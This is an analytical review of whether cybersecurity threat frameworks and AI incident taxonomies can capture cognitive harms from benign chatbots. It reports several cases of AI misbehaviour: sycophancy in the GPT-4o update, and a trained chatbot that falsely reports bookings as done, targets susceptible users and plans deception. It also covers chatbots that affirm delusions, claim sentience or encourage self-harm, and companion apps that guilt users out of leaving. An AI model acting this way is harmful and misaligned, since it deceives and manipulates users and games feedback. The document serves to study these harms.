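# Can Cybersecurity Threat Frameworks Represent Cognitive Harms from Benign AI Products?

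## Threat frameworks, incident taxonomies and harm without an attacker

Threat frameworks are structured catalogues of how attackers behave. Security teams use them to describe attacks in shared terms, detect those attacks and choose countermeasures. Well-known examples are ATT&CK, which covers intrusions into computer networks, ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems, and DISARM, which covers influence operations such as organised disinformation. An incident taxonomy is a set of fields and categories for classifying events in which an AI system did harm, whatever the cause.

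Some of the harm that AI assistants do is hard to classify in a catalogue of attacks because there is no attacker. A company can offer a chatbot in good faith, and nobody tampers with it, yet its praise can lead a user to make a ruinous decision, or its agreement can entrench a user's delusion. Whether existing frameworks and taxonomies can describe such cases depends largely on what they were designed to do.

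### What the two kinds of scheme are for

Computer security needed taxonomies because every organisation had its own terms, so investigators could not combine or compare their records of attacks. Howard and Longstaff (1998) made this complaint in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*. They wanted categories that do not overlap, that together cover every possibility, and that different people would apply in the same way. They also wanted the categories to be clear, useful and acceptable to their users, but expected any real taxonomy to fall short on some of these criteria.

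Their own scheme describes an attack as a chain in which an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target, and obtains an unauthorised result that serves some objective. The chain is useful because a defender can stop the attack by breaking any link, for instance by patching the vulnerability or encrypting the file.

Two of Howard and Longstaff's definitions make it hard to classify harm from a flattering chatbot. They define an attack as intentional, which separates it from an accident. They also define a result as unauthorised only if the system's owner or administrator did not approve it, but the chatbot's owner approved its release and may be happy with how it talks. Their list of targets, which runs from accounts and data to whole networks, contains no people. People do appear elsewhere in the scheme as a means of gaining access, since an attacker may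 talk an employee into giving up information, but the only damage the scheme covers is damage to the computer system.

ATT&CK serves similar needs today. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a common taxonomy for offence and defence that teams use to rehearse known attacks and look for gaps in their detection.

Incident recording starts with the damage. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) wrote *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* for the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy. The paper defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, including injury to health and violations of human rights. The definition does not require an attacker. The framework is meant to let governments learn from harms elsewhere, prevent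 repeats and compare reports across borders. Seven of its 29 fields are mandatory, including the severity, the type of harm (where "psychological" is an option) and how the AI system contributed.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also define incidents by their effects and include near misses, but they exclude security incidents, in which outsiders compromise a system. They add that incident reporting can serve learning or accountability but rarely serves both, because a company that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. Such records can still include intent as one field among several. One scheme in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has an intent field with "unintentional" among its possible values.

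Threat frameworks and incident taxonomies have different fields because people use them for different things. A defender has to recognise an attack in progress and interrupt it, and so needs to know what the attacker does next, what traces that leaves and what blocks it. Knowing how badly the victim suffered doesn't help the defender much. Someone who counts incidents needs the severity, the people affected, the product and the date, and can write "unknown" under the cause and still have a usable record. A good incident record may therefore contain almost nothing about the mechanism.

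### Cognitive harm from a benign product

Cognitive harm has no standard definition, but here it means damage to a person's beliefs, judgement, emotional state or control over their own decisions. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, observe that writers on cybersecurity and ethics constantly refer to harm but seldom define it precisely and have no agreed list of harms.

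Some recent work uses "cognitive harm" mainly to mean a slow loss of skill. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) connects it with chatbots that agree too readily and spare their users useful mental effort. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a similar worry as "cognitive deskilling" and links it to the ability to form and revise one's own beliefs. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) includes more acute cases, in which many small affirmations make a delusion more coherent.

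A user may lose some control over their decisions without hearing anything false about the outside world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Marchegiani's argument that conversation with an AI system is likely to undermine people's autonomy, because it is likely to make them falsely believe that the system has human-like attributes, and such false beliefs undermine autonomy. Whether conversation produces these beliefs is an empirical question, so the argument depends on evidence that users hold them.

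Some definitions of harm imply an attacker by requiring intent. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for manipulative AI behaviour, defines emotional harm as something that "deliberately inflicts" distress, fear or anxiety. Read literally, this excludes cases where a well-meant product drives a user to despair.

A benign product is an AI product that its maker offers for a legitimate purpose and that no attacker has tampered with. It may still be unsafe, and its maker may not have taken reasonable care. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an AI agent whose operator told it to reduce customer cancellations. Although the operator never asked it to make customers feel guilty, the agent discovers that aggressive, guilt-laden messages lower the cancellation rate, and it escalates into harassment.

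The agent's behaviour is a case of emergent manipulation: manipulative behaviour that arises from training or use and that nobody designed or ordered. The source can be hard for users to recognise, according to Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, because the manipulation comes out of opaque processes in the system and there may be no malicious instruction to find. (Their tool, a chat interface that warns users of manipulation, shares only its name with the DISARM framework.)

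### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Whether a machine can be manipulative without a manipulator behind it depends largely on how manipulation is defined. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) divide manipulation into four dimensions and do not insist that a definition include all of them.

Incentive comes first. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward, the score that training pushes it to maximise. Carroll and colleagues express this with a diagram of causes. Suppose the system's answer affects the user's state of mind, and the state of mind affects the rating that serves as the reward:

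answer → user's state of mind → rating

In the causal diagram, the path from the system's answer to its reward runs through the user's mind, so the system has an incentive to influence that mind even if nobody designed that incentive.

Suppose a company trains its assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users rate the answers, training makes answers like the well-rated ones more probable, and the cycle repeats. The company intends the ratings to measure helpfulness, and much of the time they do. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why a rating may not match the user's interests. People like to hear that they are right. They rate an answer right away, but any harm may come a month later. They also don't see everything the assistant did, such as a failed booking attempt. When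 ratings and interests differ, training still favors the higher-rated answers. It can therefore make an assistant flatter users without any engineer wanting it to, as long as flattering answers score a little better than honest ones with some users.

Williams and colleagues conclude that the root cause is imperfect feedback, and they expect other training methods to produce the same result. Their evidence is limited because it comes from simulated users, but their argument requires only that some people rate answers in this way. Paid raters do not solve the problem, since, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, they may approve wrong answers written in an authoritative tone.

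An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulative behaviour. A weakly trained system may never discover the behaviour that would be rewarded, and a language model can learn to manipulate by imitating the novels and internet text it was trained on, without being rewarded for it.

Intent is harder to establish. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claims about machine minds, and they say firmly that the designers remain responsible. They want to distinguish systematic patterns from flukes. One proposal they review, by Ashton, draws on criminal law and requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. Foresight is the main difficulty, because there is no simple way to inspect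 a language model's picture of the world. There is therefore no agreed test for intent, but a definition of manipulation without it would also include behaviour that happened once by accident. With a benign product, the designer by definition does not intend to manipulate, but whether the system does is an open question.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they consent to it and coercion if they don't. It is less clear what exactly the person must be unaware of, since a user may know that chatbots tend to be agreeable and still not notice it in a particular reply.

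Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's manipulation is more effective when it is covert. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw live warnings about its tactics and hidden incentives shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who saw none. Because the researchers had planted the objective, the result is about designed manipulation. Warnings might have less effect where there is no hidden objective to expose.

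The last dimension, harm, has to be judged against a baseline. Carroll and colleagues reject the person's earlier state as that baseline, because people change anyway and often for the better. For example, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises has to change its pupils' beliefs to be useful. Any other baseline involves a judgement about which changes are good.

### Process harm and outcome harm

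Separating the means of persuasion from its result eases part of that difficulty. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes outcome harm, the damage that follows from persuasion, from process harm, the wrong done by manipulative means whatever follows. Process harm occurs when a system bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits their biases, and so fails to respect their autonomy. On this view, manipulation always involves process harm, even if no outcome harm follows. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still end badly. For example, an assistant might use sound arguments to persuade someone to adopt a healthier diet, which then turns into an eating disorder.

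El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process because outcomes depend so much on the person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. They define manipulative output as output that is likely to shape or reinforce beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and that is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The definition does not mention intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same line of work, refers to "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. That word could exclude most emergent manipulation, depending on what counts as a model acting deliberately.

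The 2026 paper also measured the two harms separately, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers counted manipulative cues in replies from Google's Gemini 3 Pro as a proxy for process harm. They measured outcome harm by comparing changes in participants' beliefs or actions with those in a control group who read information cards. The number of cues did not consistently predict the size of the change. A record of an assistant's replies is therefore a poor guide to their effect on the user, and the effect is probably a poor guide to what the assistant said. The model had a covert goal in both chat conditions, so the studies did not test manipulation that arises without one.

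### Three ordinary answers

Suppose an assistant lays out the evidence on two kinds of mortgage, fairly and with its sources, and the user changes their mind. The assistant may well have had an incentive, since people rate good arguments highly, and perhaps something like a plan. Neither makes this manipulation, because the influence is open and the user can check it. If the mortgage turns out badly, there is outcome harm but no process harm.

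An assistant that calls a user's weak business plan brilliant is showing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. El-Sayed and colleagues list both flattery and sycophancy among the features that build trust and so make persuasion easier. All three parts of their definition plausibly apply if the user is about to put their savings into the plan. The user's enjoyment does not excuse the answer, and it reinforces the flattery if the system learns from user ratings. The case would be different if the user had asked for a pep talk, because they would have expected praise.

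Finally, the assistant gives the wrong date for a tax deadline because it has the date wrong. This is not deception, which on the usual account requires an intention to cause a belief that the speaker thinks is false. But the 2024 definition comes close to covering it, since a confident wrong date misrepresents information and arguably degrades the user's decision. That seems too broad. A sensible check is whether the assistant gives everyone the same wrong date or gives each user the date they were hoping for. The second pattern is something other than a mistake, even if no single conversation would reveal it.

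### Four questions for any framework

1. Must there be an adversary? For Howard and Longstaff an incident is a group of attacks, so where nobody attacked there is nothing to enter.

2. Must there be intent? A scheme can drop the attacker and keep the word "deliberately". It then matters whether the intent in question is the maker's, the operator's or the system's.

3. What counts as the thing harmed? It might be a computer, a person's health or bank balance, or their judgement. A scheme that admits only outcome harm has nothing to record until somebody gets hurt.

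4. What is the unit of record? Candidates include a technique, a single reply, a conversation and a dated event. Xu and colleagues point out that in the cases that worry them each reply was fluent, warm and appropriate where it stood, and the harm came from the sequence. Someone who records one reply at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

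## Four documented cases of manipulation without an attacker

Four documented cases are useful for testing a framework because none involved an attacker and they differ in almost every other way. They are a product update that its maker withdrew, a laboratory experiment, a collection of chat logs from people who came to harm, and an audit of companion apps. The audit is the borderline case because the app makers may have wanted the behaviour.

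### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

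OpenAI published two accounts within the week. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to the postmortem engineers write after an outage.

The longer account explains how OpenAI trains such an update. It takes a base model, fine-tunes it on a broad set of ideal answers, and then applies reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn reward. Several signals make up the reward, and they cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI weights them against each other, so the total looks roughly like this:

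total reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user approval + …

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But giving weight to one signal reduces the influence of the others. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.65, and training then makes flattery more common. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives no real ones, but it believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

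The update included changes involving user approval, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because they included no sycophancy test, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small trial, real users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the decision to release relied on the same kind of evidence that had probably skewed the training.

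Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because its metrics were good. OpenAI later admitted that this was the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat faults of personality and behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even where it can't measure them well.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports how many people were harmed. It is also unclear how far the rollback fixed the problem, since it restored an earlier GPT-4o that may have been sycophantic too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, dated July to December 2025, and found many complaints about flattery. One user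 remembered the April version as objective and thought the trouble began after May, which reverses OpenAI's chronology.

The Reddit users also disagreed about whether flattery is bad. Many found it merely irritating. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought and valued affirming answers. By a rough count based on word lists, about 9.5% of the discussion voiced serious concern and 1.4% mentioned addiction. Some users suspected that the model ended its answers with offers of more help to maximise engagement. Forum posts can't show whether flattery is a by-product of training or a business decision, because their writers see only the answers.

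### Training on simulated approval, November 2024

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues had tried making user approval the main thing a chatbot trains on. Theirs is an early result, obtained mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. The procedure was a loop:

1. A language model wrote thousands of opening situations. In some, a person confided a bad habit to a therapist-like chatbot. In others, the person wanted help with a booking, advice on a risky choice or an opinion on politics.
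2. The chatbot answered.
3. A language model playing the user rated the answer from 1 to 10.
4. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
5. They trained the chatbot to write more answers like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones. Then they ran new conversations with the updated chatbot, and continued until the ratings stopped rising.

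The chatbot behaved well at the start, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. But its answers varied at random, and when the simulated user preferred the slightly more indulgent ones, those ranked in the top sixteenth. The next version's answers then varied around a more indulgent average, so the following round could go further.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that selling the pharmacy's medicines was like taking a temporary loan. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed. Users who heard about the error tended to give low ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

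In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then tested the therapy chats with a more realistic mix, in which most users preferred sound advice and a minority were susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and candour 4, while everybody else rates encouragement 2 and candour 8. A chatbot that encourages everyone averages 2.14, and one that is candid with everyone averages 7.92. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users averages 8.02. That is only 0.10 points better than being candid with everyone, but the gain is five points in each conversation with a susceptible user. Ratings in the other conversations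 don't fall, provided that the chatbot can tell the two kinds of user apart.

The chatbot easily learned to identify susceptible users when their profiles differed from those of other users. In the main runs, the profiles hinted that susceptible users were gullible or dependent. In follow-up runs, where half the users were susceptible, the researchers removed this hint and made favourite colour the only difference. The chatbot learned that people who liked red would reward encouragement. In another run, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could identify susceptible users only from the rest of the conversation. It often guessed wrong. 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, but so were 20% of those with other users.

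The obvious defences worked poorly. The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy chats but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

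Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after the training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change at all, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble anything a susceptible user would write.

The researchers also had the chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad before it answered. There it nearly always justified the harmful answer as good for the user, and it often planned to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. This is weak evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

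The researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether the manipulation would grow. However, the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the original model.

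Later evidence supports the general mechanism better than it supports the targeting of susceptible people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters. The GPT-4o update then provided a case in a real product, with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely cause. But OpenAI does not report any such targeting, which is the more worrying half of the 2024 result. Research has since moved beyond thumbs ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) covers reinforcement learning from human feedback in general, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces sycophancy from the preference data onwards.

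### Chat logs from delusional spirals, March 2026

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot keeps affirming them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. Among messages where the model is known, about 81% involved GPT-4o and 12% the later GPT-5.

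The stories vary. One user came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another was writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with a character it played. A third, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Users sometimes helped sustain the spiral. One asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality despite the product's safeguards, then pasted the text into many new conversations. In isolation, this looks like someone circumventing a security measure, but the user was also the person being harmed.

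To analyse the logs, the researchers drafted 53 codes and narrowed them to 28. Each code is a yes-or-no label for a single message. Six concern sycophancy, such as explaining away counterevidence or telling users that their ideas have historic importance. Four cover romantic or friendly attachment, eight cover harm to oneself or others, and two cover the user's isolation and mental health. The other eight concern delusional content, including the chatbot's claims to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash applied the codes, reading each message with the three before it and scoring the match from 0 to 10. The researchers set the cut-off for a yes, usually at 7.

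Human raters then checked 560 of these labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.57, and the humans' agreement with each other was 0.61. Most of the model's errors were false positives. It had labeled 299 items in this sample "yes", and the human majority confirmed only 183 of those labels.

This affects some of the headline figures. The model labeled 37.5% of chatbot messages as ascribing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, but human checkers agreed with only 4 of the 13 such labels they saw. The figure for claims of sentience, 21.2% of chatbot messages, looks much more reliable, since the checkers agreed with 13 of 14 labels. Moore and colleagues also report some form of sycophancy in most chatbot messages, giving the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. That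 category is broad enough to include simply restating what the user said, which a good listener also does.

The best-known finding links certain chatbot tactics to longer conversations. For every message, the researchers predicted how much of the conversation was still to come:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (code present) + c × (position in the conversation)

Here e^b is the factor by which the rest of the conversation is longer after a message with that code. The factor was more than two for expressions of romantic interest by the user or the chatbot, and more than one and a half for messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

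Declarations of love may well keep people talking. But someone who is already in love with a chatbot will both say so and keep talking, and the chatbot will tend to respond in kind. Moore and colleagues accept that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it, and they call for research that can separate the two explanations.

The chatbot's responses to people in crisis need less interpretation. Two of the researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. It encouraged violent thoughts after a third of the violent messages, according to the paper's introduction and one of its charts. The main text gives 17%, which may be a mistake, because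 16.7% is the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence. The model also labeled the chatbot's replies, and the researchers did not confirm those labels.

These logs can't show how common delusional spirals are, since the participants came forward because they felt harmed and the researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show which of the 28 codes are unusual. Two participants account for almost half of the messages. Only four participants gave their age and gender, and the researchers had no diagnoses, although some participants mentioned earlier mental illness in their chats. The cases are well documented, since journalists had independently confirmed the real-life events behind some of them. But the study can't separate the chatbot's contribution from an illness that might have developed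 anyway.

### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner. Many users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person, so the app can detect that they are about to go. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations across three chat datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

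They then tested how six popular apps respond. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and sent a goodbye from a fixed list. The researchers did this 200 times per app and labelled the replies by hand. (The abstract calls these "real farewells", but no real user was involved.)

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
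| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app the researchers studied as a contrast. With Flourish included, the figure is 31%.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or ignored the goodbye. About 13% used the language of physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user by the arm.

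Three experiments measured the effect on people. In the first, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, they stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. All five manipulative replies kept them longer. The strongest was a hook, in which the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. People who received it stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average.

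Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that people wrote in response to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

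In the third experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these farewells from an imaginary app. Needy and coercive messages made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hook had neither effect, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only engagement and complaints would conclude that the hook was the best of the five messages.

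The outcome harm in these experiments is slight, at most an extra minute and a half of chat. The process harm is easier to see, because the companion responds to a clear wish to leave by appealing to the person's curiosity or guilt. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether repeated exposure does lasting damage, particularly to adolescents or people who depend on a companion for support.

The researchers also leave open where the behaviour comes from, listing three possibilities: optimisation of the model, prompts written by developers, and a side effect of fine-tuning. They began with the hypothesis that companies build it in, since most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising and so profit when people stay. Flourish showed none of this behaviour, which they take as a sign that a company's aims make a difference. But Flourish differs from the other apps in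 several ways, and an audit of replies cannot show the instructions or training behind them.

Chai's developers have published research on training chatbots for engagement, and Williams and colleagues suggest that such training could explain an earlier case in which a Chai chatbot encouraged a vulnerable user to harm himself. Yet Chai has the lowest rate of manipulative farewells of the five commercial companions in the table. This counts against engagement training as the main cause of these farewells, but doesn't rule it out, because the other companies may do more of it without publishing anything.

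Role-play could be another source. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and on Character.ai, at least, users create the characters. A character written as a jealous lover may protest at a goodbye because that fits the role. Role-play can't be the whole explanation either, since Replika offers a single supportive companion and still produced manipulative replies 31% of the time.

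The kind of case depends on where the companion's behaviour came from, though the user sees the same message regardless. If a developer told the companion to keep people from leaving, somebody intended the pressure, even though the product is legal and nobody tampered with it. If the behaviour came out of training, it is emergent manipulation, like the flattery in GPT-4o.

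## ATT&amp;CK: a catalogue of what attackers do

ATT&CK grew out of mock attacks at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. One team imitated known intruders on part of MITRE's own network while another tried to detect them, and both needed the same list of things intruders do. Strom and colleagues date the first version to September 2013. When MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015, it had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

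The current release, v20, came out on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE keeps smaller catalogues for mobile devices and industrial control systems.

### The parts of the catalogue

Strom and colleagues show how the parts fit together using the example of a Windows password theft by APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

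1. The tactic is the attacker's reason for acting. Here it is Credential Access, because the attacker wants login details.
2. The technique is the means. Here it is OS Credential Dumping, which means copying login details out of the operating system.
3. A sub-technique is a more specific version of the means, such as reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins.
4. The procedure is what a particular attacker did. APT28 might use PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to inject code into LSASS and scrape its memory.

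Other entries describe the groups, campaigns and software that use these techniques. A group is a known set of attackers, such as APT28. A campaign is a series of intrusions over a limited period. Software entries cover malware and legitimate tools that attackers use.

The rest of the catalogue is for defenders. A mitigation is a measure that stops a technique from working, such as keeping backups or dividing a network into segments. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that v18 replaced the block of detection advice inside each technique with separate entries. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) describes a detection strategy as a general approach to spotting a technique, and an analytic as the specific logic for one platform. All these entries link to each other, so a bank worried about APT28 can look up the group's techniques and check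 its defences against each one.

### What MITRE admits

When someone proposes a new technique, Strom and colleagues consider what the behaviour accomplishes, how it works, who uses it, what it requires, and how defenders could detect or stop it. If the behaviour differs enough from existing entries, they add it as a new technique. Otherwise, they add it as a sub-technique or as a detail in an existing entry.

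Process injection, in which an attacker hides malicious code inside a running program, has its own entry because many groups use it and it differs from related techniques. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands through a badly secured web page, is also very common, but it appears only as a detail under Exploit Public-Facing Application. Strom and colleagues treat it as another way to exploit a flawed public website, and its variants don't need different defences.

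ATT&CK also requires evidence that attackers behave this way. The 2020 revision of Strom and colleagues' paper left some room for methods that only red teams (testers who play the attacker) had used. MITRE's *Contribute* now excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and anything known only from red-team exercises. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* still mentions published research that closely matches what attackers commonly do, so MITRE may be a little less strict in practice.

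ATT&CK can include behaviours that aren't harmful in themselves. It covers the use of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings, because intruders run it to learn about the network they have entered. Administrators run the same command when fixing a bad connection, so Strom and colleagues advise against raising an alarm every time someone uses it. Similarly, MITRE could add flattery as a technique if attackers used it to win their victims' trust. The GPT-4o update still wouldn't be an example of that technique, just as an administrator checking the network isn't an example of an intrusion.

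### Sorting by purpose

ATT&CK classifies actions by the attacker's purpose. Strom and colleagues list file deletion in two places, once for attackers trying to cover their tracks and once for attackers trying to destroy data, though the computer may do the same thing in both cases.

In April 2026, v19 took this further by splitting the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists among the release's biggest changes. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a guide from a security software vendor, describes Defense Evasion as the most bloated tactic and explains the split by the attacker's intent. Stealth covers attackers who hide among normal activity while the defences keep running, so defenders need to look for more evidence. When attackers break the defences, which is Defense Impairment, defenders need to contain the attack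 immediately.

The split also divided a single technique. Exploiting a software flaw to get past a defence now falls under Exploitation for Stealth if the goal was to hide, or Exploitation for Defense Impairment if the goal was to break something. D3 Security adds that MITRE puts some techniques under both tactics because attackers don't always have one clear intent.

Most techniques kept their ID numbers through the split, which suggests that one can describe an action without settling why somebody did it. But ATT&CK still requires each technique to list one or more tactics, which are the purposes it serves, and MITRE begins its definitions of both new tactics with "The adversary is trying to".

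### Entering the GPT-4o update

The table uses the main fields that Strom and colleagues describe, and treats flattery as the technique.

| Field | What belongs there | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | A behaviour and how an adversary takes advantage of it | "Flattering the user" works as a name, but no adversary took advantage of it |
| Tactic | The adversary's reason for acting | None |
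| Platform | The system the adversary is operating within | ChatGPT, with no adversary in it |
| Group or campaign | Known attackers, or a series of intrusions | A product release with dates but no intrusion |
| Software | Malware, or a tool that attackers use | GPT-4o, which nobody was using against its users |
| Impact type (Impact techniques only) | Loss of integrity or availability | Neither, on an ordinary reading |
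| Detection | Data and methods that reveal the technique | Chat logs, or a test for sycophancy |
| Mitigation | Measures that stop the technique from working | The new system prompt and the return to the earlier version |

Detection and mitigation are the easiest fields to fill because they concern the behaviour itself. The other fields don't fit because they depend on an attacker or on damage to a computer system. There is no field for the most useful facts about the case, which are the new reward signal, the testers' doubts and the decision to launch anyway. An analyst could put them in the description, but then nobody could search for other cases with the same cause.

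None of ATT&CK's impact types covers the damage to the user's judgement. MITRE added the Impact tactic in 2019 to cover sabotage such as ransomware, and limited it to attacks on the integrity or availability of information or systems. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. Strom and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes the balance of a bank account in a database. That attacker corrupts a correct record, while GPT-4o produced a bad answer of its own. A flattering answer could be called inaccurate, since it tells the user that a poor plan is a good one, but if every bad answer were a breach of integrity, every mistake in an encyclopedia would be one too.

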